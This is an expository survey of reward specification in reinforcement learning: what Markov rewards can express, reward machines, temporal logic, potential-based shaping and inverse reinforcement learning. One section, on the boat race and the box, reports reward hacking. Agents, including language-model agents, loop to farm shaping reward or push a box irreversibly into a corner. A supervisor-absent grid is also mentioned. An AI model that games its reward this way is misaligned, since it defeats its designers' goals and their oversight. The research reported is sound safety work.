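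Suppose a designer has several reward functions and a rule that ranks policies by combining their scores on each. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce this ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does. Policies with equal scores on every original reward must tie in the ranking, so they must also have equal value under the single reward. The scores and this value are all linear in how often the policy takes each action, so the value must be a weighted sum of the scores, plus a constant.

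For example, suppose one objective gives a point for each trip over the flowers, because that route is fast, and another gives a point for each trip on the gravel, because that route spares the flowers. A robot that crosses the flowers with probability p scores an average of p per trip on the first objective and 1 − p on the second. If the gardener wants the lower of the two averages to be as high as possible, she wants p = ½. Under any single Markov reward, the value is linear in p, so ½ can be best only if every p is equally good.

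The theorem also rules out strict rankings of objectives, limits on one objective, and scoring a policy by how many targets it meets, except in degenerate cases where the objectives never really conflict. A single reward can still lead to the right behaviour. In the garden without wind, a penalty above 1.71 produces the same best policy as ranking the flowers first. But the penalty puts some other policies in the wrong order, and how much that matters depends on which policies the algorithm is likely to produce.

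### Risk

Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth more on average. Economists represent this preference with a utility that rises more slowly the more money a person has. A designer might similarly want an agent to prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0.

Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the total reward it has collected. A reward of 5 then adds √5, or about 2.24, if the agent has collected nothing, but √9 − √4 = 1 if it has already collected 4. A Markov reward can't depend on what the agent has already collected, so it must be the same in both cases.

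Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. None of the usual risk-averse utilities has that form. The proof considers trajectories that may be impossible in a particular environment, so the result can fail in some environments. One example is an environment where paths branch and never meet again, because each state there determines the path that led to it.

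The result also depends on a fixed discount factor. If the discount may vary from step to step, as Bowling and colleagues allow, a reward function can express one standard form of risk aversion. Suppose the original rewards are never negative and the designer doesn't discount them. She can make the agent maximise the average of 1 − e^(−αG), where G is the total reward and α is a positive number, by replacing each reward r with 1 − e^(−αr) and discounting everything after it by e^(−αr). The accumulated discount then encodes how much reward the agent has already collected.

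### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate's third family consists of *modal* tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent doesn't have to go back, but it must never enter a place it can't return from.

In any one environment, a designer can express this task by finding all the states from which there is no way back and penalising entry to them. But the list of those states changes if somebody puts a one-way gate between Gravel 1 and Gravel 2. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function expresses such a task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on the dynamics. They consider this a serious limit because reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments the designer doesn't know. A program that takes the dynamics as input could compute the right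 penalties, but the agent or its designer would have to learn the dynamics first.

### Reward machines

A *reward machine* gives the agent a small memory of past events. It has a finite number of states, and events in the environment move it from one to another. The reward depends on the machine's state and the latest event. As *RM-VLM* (2026) explains, the agent learns a policy over pairs of environment state and machine state, and the reward is Markov over these pairs.

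For the two deliveries, the machine needs to store only the morning route. It starts the day in a neutral state and moves to "crossed" or "kept off" after the morning delivery. In the evening, it gives a reward of 1 if the robot takes the other route (FG or GF) and 0 if the robot repeats the morning route (FF or GG), then returns to neutral. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves the two-state counterexample in a similar way, by constructing a richer state. For the "same direction" task, it is enough to add the last action to the state.

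Once the machine is part of the state, ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning work again. Knowing the machine's structure can also speed up learning. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) reports that, in grid tests, an algorithm with this knowledge needed about a hundredth as much experience as the best published alternatives, and in one case about a thousandth.

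Somebody has to write the machine or infer it from data, and the agent needs a reliable way to detect the events. A finite machine also can't count without limit. It can check that the robot brings back every flowerpot it took out if there are at most ten, but not if there could be any number. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) removes this restriction with a language that can store variables, but the number of states may then be infinite.

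*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that ordinary reward machines also output fixed numbers, so they can't represent noisy rewards. A designer who writes her own machine can use the average reward instead. The restriction matters more when an algorithm has to infer the machine from rewards it observes.

### Temporal logic

In *linear temporal logic*, a designer writes a formula with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and the agent maximises the probability that the formula comes true. For example, the designer can write "always stay off the flowers, and eventually reach Goal" without choosing any numerical rewards or penalties.

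The words "always" and "eventually" have no deadline, which makes learning difficult. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that an agent can be confident of having a near-best policy after a limited amount of experience only if the formula's truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. This includes "reach Goal within ten moves" but excludes "eventually reach Goal", because over unlimited time an event too rare to show up in training can still decide whether the agent succeeds. Discounting avoids this problem because rewards in the distant future hardly count.

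A formula is also either true or false of a given course of events. Suppose the gardener in the garden without wind prefers the gravel route to the flower route, and the flower route to never arriving. Each of these three policies makes a formula certainly true or certainly false, so the formula can give them only two different scores and can't rank all three, though ordinary rewards can.

### Comparing the alternatives

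In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compare seventeen ways of specifying an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they prove whether the first can express every ordering of policies that the second can. Reward machines can express every ordering that Markov rewards can. Both can express some orderings that temporal logic can't, and temporal logic can express some that neither of them can.

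A tiny change in behaviour can change a formula's score completely but a discounted reward's value only slightly. Suppose the robot makes deliveries forever and steps on the flowers with probability q on each trip. Under the formula "never step on the flowers", its score is 1 if q is 0 and 0 for any larger q, because it is then certain to step on them eventually. With a discounted reward, even one from a reward machine, a slight change in q changes the value only slightly. An average reward over unlimited time is unaffected by anything that happens only at the beginning, so trampling the flowers once in the first week would make no difference.

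The most expressive of the seventeen formalisms let the designer rank policies in almost any order, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no general method can optimise efficiently for objectives written in them. Their comparison covers only policies that choose actions based only on the current state. If policies may also use the past, some of the relations between formalisms change, and reward machines can express orderings that several formalisms originally ranked above them cannot.

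In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, David Abel and Mark Ho propose to think of all these formalisms as languages. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. It is part of the syntax, and its meaning is the preference over policies that results when an agent adds up and discounts its rewards. Two different reward functions mean the same if they produce the same preference. Languages can then differ in what they can express and also in how easy they are to compute with, and Markov reward remains attractive largely because methods such as value iteration work so well with it. (Abel and Ho restate the 2021 theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set of policies. That is too strong. With one state and two actions, the designer can make either action best or both equally good, and there are no other sets to express.)

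### How much a larger state can fix

If the state may contain the whole history, Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition is no longer needed. Any preference that satisfies the other four can be expressed by a reward function, where the reward for each step is the change that step makes to the utility of the history so far. Such rewards can express the two deliveries, the "same direction" task and risk-averse utilities. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops axioms for preferences that depend on the past, as a basis for reducing the history to a smaller state.

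This helps only if the designer can change the states. A programmer who builds a grid world can add a variable in a few minutes, but someone who trains a robot on camera images may have no reliable record of whether it has crushed any flowers.

Adding memory to the state also doesn't help when preferences break independence or continuity. Even with a perfect record of every history, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, and a strict ranking or a limit on a probability can't be expressed as such an average. If the gardener requires the chance of a crossing to be at most one in ten on each trip, the robot can't tell from anything it records during the trip whether it has complied. A counter in the state is enough if she instead means that the robot may cross on at most one of every ten trips.

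## Rewarding steps along the way, and the loops this can cause

A reward function can express a task exactly and still be hard to learn from. If the only reward is at the goal, an agent that starts by moving at random learns nothing until it reaches the goal by chance, which might never happen in a large environment. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a university lecture, compares this to training a dog to fetch slippers. The owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, and then for picking them up, instead of waiting for it to fetch them by chance. Researchers call rewarding these intermediate steps *reward shaping*.

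The dog's owner can stop rewarding the early steps once the dog has learned them. A reward function usually stays the same throughout training, so an agent may get more reward by repeating the early steps than by finishing the task.

### Pacing in front of Goal

Suppose the gardener praises the robot with a reward of b for every move that brings it closer to Goal, including the move into Goal, and gives nothing for moves away. If the robot goes straight across the flowers, its return is

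b + 0.9 × (10 + b) = 9 + 1.9b.

It could also step onto the Flowerbed, step back to Start, and repeat this forever. It then earns praise on every other move, for a return of

b + 0.81b + 0.81²b + … = b/0.19, or about 5.26b.

Pacing is better if b is above about 2.68. With praise of 3, for example, it returns 15.79 and finishing returns 14.7. The threshold falls to about 0.21 if γ is 0.99, and without discounting any praise at all is enough. (A constant bonus for every move can also keep the robot out of Goal, but here the gardener rewards only good moves.)

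In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described such a loop in a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards its goal and didn't penalise it for driving away. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Parr gives the example of a soccer robot that gets a reward for touching the ball. It "vibrates" beside the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score.

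The gardener could also penalise moves away from Goal. With praise of 3, any penalty above 0.23 would stop the pacing. But to calculate that number, she needs to know the garden's layout, the reward for Goal and the discount factor.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress that needs no such calculation. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, with 0 for the state that ends the episode. For every move from s to s′, she then adds this to the original reward:

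F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem is that this leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were, whatever the dynamics and whatever potentials she picks.

To see why, add up the extra rewards along any course of events that starts in s₀:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀) and a last term. The last term is 0 if the episode ends, and discounting shrinks it towards 0 if the episode never ends. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount. Likewise, the value of every action in a state s changes by −Φ(s), so the actions keep their order. Klassen points out that the same holds for policies that aren't optimal, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

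If the potential in the garden is −3 times the number of moves to Goal, it is −6 for Start, −3 for the Flowerbed and 0 for Goal. The step onto the flowers now gets an extra reward of 0.9 × (−3) + 6 = 3.3, and the step back gets an extra reward of 0.9 × (−6) + 3 = −2.4.

| Behaviour | No shaping | Praise of 3 for moves towards Goal | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 9 | 14.70 | 15 |
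| Gravel route | 7.29 | 14.61 | 13.29 |
| Pacing forever | 0 | 15.79 | 6 |

Pacing still collects extra reward, but the total is 6, and the robot gets the same 6 whatever else it does.

The optimal values would make an ideal potential. In the garden, the shaped reward for each move would then equal its advantage, which is 0 for stepping from Start onto the flowers and −1.71 for going up to the gravel. The robot could choose the best action by looking only at the next reward. A designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train the robot, but a rough estimate of them can also help.

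### Why no other addition is always safe

Ng and colleagues also prove the converse. If the designer knows nothing about the dynamics or the original rewards, potential-based terms are the only ones she can safely add. She can also multiply all the rewards by a positive number.

Suppose the designer adds some other reward F that depends on the action. In some environments, two actions will lead to the same next state but F will favour one of them. If the original reward slightly favoured the other, the agent will now choose wrongly. To rule this out, F can depend only on the current state s and the next state s′.

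In another environment, an agent in s can either end the episode at once or move to s′ and end it from there. The first choice collects F(s,end), and the second collects F(s,s′) + γF(s′,end). If these differ, F again adds more reward to one choice, and the agent would choose wrongly if the original reward were slightly higher for the other. So the two must be equal for every pair of states. Defining Φ(s) as −F(s,end) then gives F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

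A designer who knows the environment has more freedom. In the garden, for example, praise of 2 for every move towards Goal is harmless, even though it isn't potential-based.

### What shaping does for learning

Ng and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on square grids with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In the design Klassen describes, each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, each step had a reward of −1, and there was no discounting. Since a move made about 0.8 cells of progress on average, they estimated a cell's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and used this estimate as the potential. A cell 18 moves away had a potential of −22.5. Agents learned faster with this potential than without shaping. They also learned faster with a potential half as large, even though it was wrong by a factor of two.

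In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the state recorded which flags it had. The potential was

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed in total. Each flag therefore raised the potential by a fifth of t. This sped up learning too, and a more carefully estimated potential did so further.

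Parr mentions a result by Wiewiora that explains what the agent gains. For a Q-learning agent, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the table at Φ(s) instead of 0. The potential is a first guess about which states are good, which experience then corrects. A bad guess can slow the agent down, but it doesn't change what the agent should do. (For the same reason, someone who infers a reward function from optimal behaviour can't tell which potential it contains.)

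Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping also depends on the agent's initial Q-values and on the original rewards. With the garden potentials above, a robot that bumps against the edge in Start gets 0.9 × (−6) + 6 = 0.6 each time. If its Q-values start at zero, it may waste time bumping before it learns better. Raising every potential except Goal's by 6 makes that reward 0 without changing which cells the potential favours. They find that a constant shift like this can make shaping more effective.

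### How people use praise and punishment

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether human teachers avoid loops without the help of a theorem. Participants trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A dog started in the bottom left corner and had to reach a house in the top right by going up twice and right twice, without entering the four garden tiles.

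In the first experiment, 39 people each judged all 24 possible moves, one at a time, on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Of these, 36 gave feedback containing at least one loop that would leave a dog better off, according to what they themselves said dogs prefer. One such loop, along the path, down through the garden and back to the start, earned 1.20 on average.

Two patterns were common. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, much like a state-action reward. A dog could exploit this by cutting through the garden, because it also earned praise for leaving it. Sixteen people praised any step onto the path and punished any step into the garden, much like a state-based reward given on arrival. Their dogs could keep earning praise by walking up and down the path.

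Ho and colleagues then had 540 people, in three studies, train learning algorithms that responded to their feedback. Four of the six algorithms maximised reward. The other two treated feedback as evidence about what the teacher wanted. These two started with a list of up to 2,592 possible policies and, after each piece of feedback, gave more weight to the policies that a teacher would probably have used that feedback to teach.

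People taught all the algorithms to stay on the path, but only the two that interpreted the feedback went into the house consistently. The reward maximisers tended to loop. In all three studies, the maximisers that could plan ahead did worse overall than those that learned by trial and error, presumably because they were better at finding loops. The teachers had been told that their bonus depended on the learner's success, yet they didn't reduce their praise when a learner exploited it. The task wasn't too hard for reward maximisers, since a simulated teacher that rewarded only entering the house, and punished wrong moves, taught all six algorithms to do it.

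Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to communicate that an action was right. A standard learner instead treats each judgement as an amount of something valuable and adds them up, so two correct moves with a wrong one between them can be worth more than finishing the task. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* later found that people view punishment similarly, expecting a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

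Knox and Stone had already described a related problem in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* in 2015. People give more positive reward than negative, so an agent can gain by putting off the end of a task. They found that the problem can persist even in tasks that never end, if the agent updates its estimates mostly for states near its current one. The agent may then settle into a rewarding loop nearby before it learns the value of going further.

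Human feedback also changes as the learner improves, which a fixed reward function can't represent. In another of Ho and colleagues' experiments, 41 people trained a dog that was programmed to improve whatever they did. Their praise for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.05 a day, but it was still 0.43 after a week of perfect performance. By then the loop through the garden earned 0.19 on average, which was not significantly different from zero. In 2017, MacGlashan and colleagues presented an algorithm for such feedback in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. It treats praise as a judgement that an action is better than what the learner usually does, so praise for a correct step can fade once the learner takes that step every time.

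### The boat race and the box

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turns problems like these into small test environments. In each one, the agent learns from a visible reward. Some also have a different, hidden score that measures what the designers want.

In the *boat race*, the agent should sail clockwise around a ring of eight cells. Every second cell is an arrow tile, which gives a reward of 3 when the agent enters it clockwise, and every move has a penalty of 1. A lap earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 in eight moves, and stepping onto an arrow tile and back off it earns 3 − 2 = 1 in two moves. Either behaviour therefore earns 50 in an episode of 100 moves. The visible reward gives the agent no reason to prefer racing to going back and forth, although the hidden score counts only progress around the track.

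Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. They ran each agent 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. In the boat race, both agents earned a high visible reward by going back and forth.

Leike and colleagues suggest that one way to understand the problem is that the reward isn't potential-based. But potential-based rewards alone wouldn't make the agent race. Without discounting, they add up to 0 over a lap, just as they do when the agent goes back and forth, because both end where they began. A penalty of 3 for stepping back off an arrow tile would work better, because the agent would then lose 2 every two moves by going back and forth but still earn 4 per lap.

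The *side-effects* environment has no loop. A box stands between the agent and its goal, which is worth 50, and each move again costs 1. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a longer way that pushes it to the side. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the totals:

| Behaviour | Visible reward | Hidden score |
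|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Push the box to the side | 43 | 43 |

A2C and Rainbow moved the box regardless of whether they could move it back. A visible penalty of more than 2 for getting the box stuck in the corner would fix the problem in this grid. Leike and colleagues want a more general solution, such as a bias towards reversible actions, because designers can't list every side effect in advance.

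Later work found the same failures in larger environments and newer systems. Agents trained in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a more complex test of side effects, did their tasks well but tended to cause a lot of damage. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of the 2017 grids to language models without telling them the goal. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini got stuck going back and forth between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller models on the visible reward, and all four learned to go back and forth. The two largest ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

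Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, since the models never tried a full lap. But trying one might not have helped, because laps and going back and forth each earn a visible reward of about 25 in a 50-move episode. The model that did complete laps earned 24. Instructions worked better for another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Its average hidden score rose from −9 to 22 when Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps, though this was still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without being told.

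### Steps and outcomes in language-model agents

Language-model agents that shop online or do simulated household chores often take many actions before they get a reward for success. GRPO, a common training method, compares several attempts at the same task and gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so it penalizes useful steps in failed attempts. Developers can train a second model to score each step, but the agent may learn to exploit that model's errors. GiGPO, a method from 2025, compares actions that different attempts took in the same state. *RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines the attempts into a map of states and gives each state a potential of γᵈ, where d is the shortest known distance to success. An action's reward is the change in potential, so the rewards around any loop add up to zero. On household tasks, a small model trained this way succeeded 62.8%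 of the time, compared with 50.0% for GRPO alone and 48.4% for GRPO with the best step-scoring model tested. In a matched comparison using a larger model, RewardFlow beat GiGPO by 4.2 percentage points. These tasks reward the outcome the designers want, and step-level credit helps the agent find it, but such credit can't add something that the outcome reward leaves out. Çağatan and Zhao found GiGPO no better than GRPO on two other safety grids, including one where the visible reward omits a penalty whenever a supervisor is away. The agents never tried the safe route in that grid, so GiGPO had no safe actions to compare with the unsafe ones.

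## Inferring a reward function from behaviour and using it in a changed environment

Designers often find it easier to demonstrate a task than to write a reward function for it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) mention uses such as studying animals, finding rewards for tasks that are hard to specify by hand, and learning what people want.

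A robot could also copy the demonstrator's policy directly, but that policy only lists actions for the original environment. A robot that infers the reward function can maximise that reward again in a changed environment. For example, if somebody closes a path, the robot can look for another way to reach the demonstrator's goal. However, the inferred reward often doesn't lead to the right behaviour in the new environment.

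### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

If a demonstrator always takes the best action, its behaviour reveals very little about its reward function. A reward of 0 for everything fits the behaviour, because every action is then optimal. Any positive reward for the actions the demonstrator took, with 0 for all others, also fits.

Researchers therefore often assume a slightly random demonstrator that chooses better actions more often:

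π(a|s) = exp([Q(s,a) − V(s)]/λ),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and λ sets how random the choices are. With λ = 1, an action whose Q is 1.71 higher than another's is about 5.5 times as likely. (Q and V here include a bonus for randomness, so they differ somewhat from ordinary values.) After enough observations, a learner can work out every advantage A(s,a) from these frequencies.

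Even that doesn't determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the learner can pick any values v for the states, and exactly one state-action reward will then produce both those values and the observed behaviour:

r(s,a) = A(s,a) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′), summed over all next states s′.

In the garden, the learner has to infer 20 rewards, one for each of four actions in five cells. The action probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so the behaviour provides only three independent numbers per cell, or 15 in all. The other five numbers are the values v of the five cells, which the learner can choose freely.

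This example uses the garden without penalties, with its ordinary values to keep the arithmetic simple. If the learner sets every v to 0, the inferred reward is the advantage, which is 0 for going right in Start and −1.71 for going up. If it uses the true values, it recovers the gardener's original reward: 0 + 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for going right in Start, −1.71 + 9 − 0.9 × 8.1 = 0 for going up, and 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 for going right in the Flowerbed.

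### The blocked route

Both rewards lead to the same behaviour in the original garden. Suppose the gardener then fences off the Flowerbed, so that a robot trying to enter it stays where it is.

A robot with the advantages as its reward still gets 0 for going right in Start, although the fence now blocks the move, and it still gets −1.71 for going up. No action has a positive reward, so the robot can do no better than 0, which it gets by pushing against the fence forever. A robot with a reward of 10 for entering Goal takes the gravel route instead.

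The learner could also store each advantage as a transition reward, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which depends on the state s′ that the robot actually reaches. Pushing against the fence then earns 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 each time, because the robot stays in Start.

| Behaviour in the fenced garden | Advantages stored by action | Advantages stored by next cell | 10 for entering Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push against the fence forever | 0 | −9 | 0 |
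| Take the gravel | −1.71 | −1.71 | 7.29 |

The first robot fails because its reward for an action includes the benefit of where that action used to lead. Rewards on actions don't always have this problem. A reward of 10 for going right in the Flowerbed and for going down in Gravel 3 would also send the robot along the gravel. But a learner that has only seen the original garden can't tell this reward from the advantages.

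### Restricting the reward to states

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose to avoid the problem by looking only for rewards that depend on the current state. They call a reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics being considered. They prove that a learned state-based reward is disentangled for all dynamics under these conditions:

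- The true reward also depends only on the state.
- The demonstrator is random in the way described above, and the learned reward reproduces its policy in the original environment.
- All the states are *linked*. Two states are linked if a single state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The garden meets the last condition, partly because a robot that bumps against the edge stays in its cell. Suppose the robot had to move to a neighbouring cell at every step, in a task that never ends. If the cells were coloured like a chessboard, the robot would alternate between light and dark cells, and no light cell would be linked to a dark one. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every light cell and subtracting 10 from that of every dark cell would then leave the robot's behaviour unchanged. Starting from a light cell, the extra rewards come to 9 −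 0.9 × 10 = 0 over every two steps, whichever way the robot goes. But if the robot could stand still in a new environment, it might stay on a light cell forever to keep collecting the extra 9.

Cao and colleagues point out that the condition is imprecise about actions and, on some readings, insufficient. If there is only one action, all the states may be linked, but a learner can't infer anything about the reward from watching the demonstrator. They prove a corrected version for environments where moves never fail, or where each state has enough actions that are sufficiently different from one another. In these environments, a learner can determine a state-based reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked.

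The unknown constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but in the garden it could keep the robot out of Goal, as the gardener's bonus for every move did.

Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward must depend only on the state if it is to work under all dynamics. In their example, an agent in a starting state can choose action a, which leads to state A, or action b, which leads to state B. Leaving A gives a reward of 1, leaving B gives −1, and either way the agent returns to the start. The best policy stays the same if the agent instead gets the 1 for choosing a and the −1 for choosing b. But if the dynamics change so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent rewarded for its actions keeps choosing a and so keeps going to B.

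This converse holds for rewards on states and actions, since two actions may turn out to have the same effect. But the theorem as stated also covers transition rewards, for which it is too strong. A state-based reward with potential-based shaping added also works under any dynamics, which is why the robot with advantages stored by next cell took the gravel too.

### Three experiments with changed environments

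The method that Fu and colleagues tested, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* or AIRL, trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier estimates whether a move came from the demonstrator or from the policy. Its estimate that the move came from the demonstrator is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing that action. The policy then learns from the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s), so it improves by making moves that look like the demonstrator's. The two take turns until the classifier can't tell them apart.

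At that point f is the demonstrator's advantage, which is the reward that failed in the fenced garden. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is the reward they keep, and h accounts for the effects of planning ahead. They prove that, if moves never fail and the theorem's conditions hold, g equals the true reward and h equals the optimal values, each up to a constant. They also tested a version in which g may depend on the action.

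Fu and colleagues first used randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one state and 0 elsewhere. The state-only version recovered this reward, while the state-action version learned something close to the advantage. They then changed the dynamics. An agent trained on the state-only reward did as well as one trained on the true reward, but an agent trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than one acting at random.

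In the second test, the agent had to get around a wall in a small maze, going left during the demonstrations and right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward led the agent to the goal consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the agent to take its old path, which the wall now blocked.

In the third test, the demonstrator was a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards. Fu and colleagues then disabled and shrank two of its legs, so it had to find another way to move. With the state-only AIRL reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. These are average scores over five runs:

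| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy copied from the healthy ant | −58.8 |
| State-action reward from an older method | −44.8 |
| State-only reward from the same older method | −43.4 |
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

The older method learned poorly even in the original environment, so restricting its reward to states didn't help. The ant trained on AIRL's reward did move, but it scored less than half as much as an ant trained on the true reward. One likely reason is that the demonstrations contained only positions that a healthy running ant gets into, and a crawling ant gets into others.

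Later experiments found an effect in the same direction but of different sizes. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested both versions of AIRL again. In the maze, the state-only reward scored −8.07 and the state-action reward −19.28. With the disabled ant, they scored 175.51 and 46.12, so the state-action reward didn't fail completely there. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022), by Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, used a different method with a state-only reward and a single demonstration. It scored 187.69 on the disabled ant, compared with 320.15 for the true reward. The choice of learning algorithm also seems to matter. In one group of tests in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the best results came from rewards that AIRL had inferred while training its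 policy with the PPO algorithm.

### When the demonstrator cares about actions

The theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. If the demonstrator's reward also depends on its actions, a state-only reward can fail in a new environment, just as the advantages did.

Suppose the demonstrator in the windy garden has a penalty of 1.7 for choosing to step onto the flowers, but none for being blown there. With a gust probability of 0.2, it takes the gravel. A learner restricted to states could explain this with a penalty of 2 for arriving in the Flowerbed for any reason, since the gravel route then returns 7.092 and the short route 7. Now the gust probability rises to 0.5:

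| Reward | Short route | Gravel route | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's: −1.7 for choosing the step | 7.3 | 7.695 | gravel |
| Learner's: −2 for arriving | 7 | 6.795 | flowers |

The demonstrator would stay on the gravel, but the learner's robot walks across the flowers.

Sometimes behaviour rules out every state-based reward. If a demonstrator usually steps carefully between the plants and rarely tramples them, although both actions lead to the same cell, its preference can't come from a reward on cells. In Cao and colleagues' general test, a state-based reward fits only if a single set of state values explains all the differences between action probabilities. This condition gives far more equations than unknowns, so most behaviour would fail the test.

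Restricting the reward to states may also make imitation worse when the environment stays the same. Fu and colleagues compared the two versions of AIRL on four standard control tasks, and the state-only version scored lower on all of them. The gap was small on two tasks, but on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the other scored 1839.8. If the true reward includes a penalty for using the motors, a reward on states can't fully express it. This may not explain the whole gap. With the method of Zeng and colleagues, the state-only version did better on Half-Cheetah, with 4472.85 against 4086.92, and worse on three of the other four tasks.

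A designer who uses a state-only reward therefore assumes that the demonstrator's goals depend only on states, not on actions. This is reasonable for an ant that only has to run forwards, but less reasonable for a person who is trying to keep a promise or avoid stepping on flowers.

### Learning from several demonstrators

Another way to identify the reward is to observe demonstrators that share it but face different circumstances. Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators are enough to determine a state-action reward up to a constant, if their discount factors or their dynamics differ in the right way. The second demonstrator helps because it has the same immediate rewards as the first, but it weighs the future differently or its actions lead to different states.

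In the garden, a learner that has watched one robot can still choose five numbers freely. If it also watches a second robot with a different known discount factor in the same garden, the equations leave no numbers free. If the second robot has the same discount factor but lives in the fenced garden, three numbers stay free. The fence changes only where two moves lead, going right in Start and going down in Gravel 2, so it adds only two equations. These rule out the advantages as the reward, because the second robot mostly takes the gravel instead of pushing against the fence.

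These results assume that the learner knows the demonstrators' policies exactly, but in practice it has a limited number of demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the inferred reward function can then work very badly in a changed environment. Its example has a good state, with a reward of 1, and a bad state, with a reward of 0. In the first environment, the agent lands in the bad state with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it very slightly.

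Knowing the exact policies in these two environments would be enough to identify the reward. But neither demonstrator has much control over which state it moves to, so its choices reveal almost nothing about which state it prefers. A reward with the sign reversed, −1 in the good state, fits the first demonstrator's behaviour perfectly and the second's almost perfectly. In a third environment, where an agent in the good state can choose between staying and leaving, this reward gives it an incentive to leave.

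Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much two environments differ by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees. If the learned reward fits both demonstrators to within a small error, the loss in any new environment is at most

error / (C × sin²(θ/2)),

where C depends on the problem. At 10 degrees this bound is about 66 times as large as at 90. It can also be far too loose to use. In the most common setting, 1/C contains the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ), which with four actions and γ = 0.9 is about 17 million. It is a worst-case bound, however, and the real loss may be much smaller.

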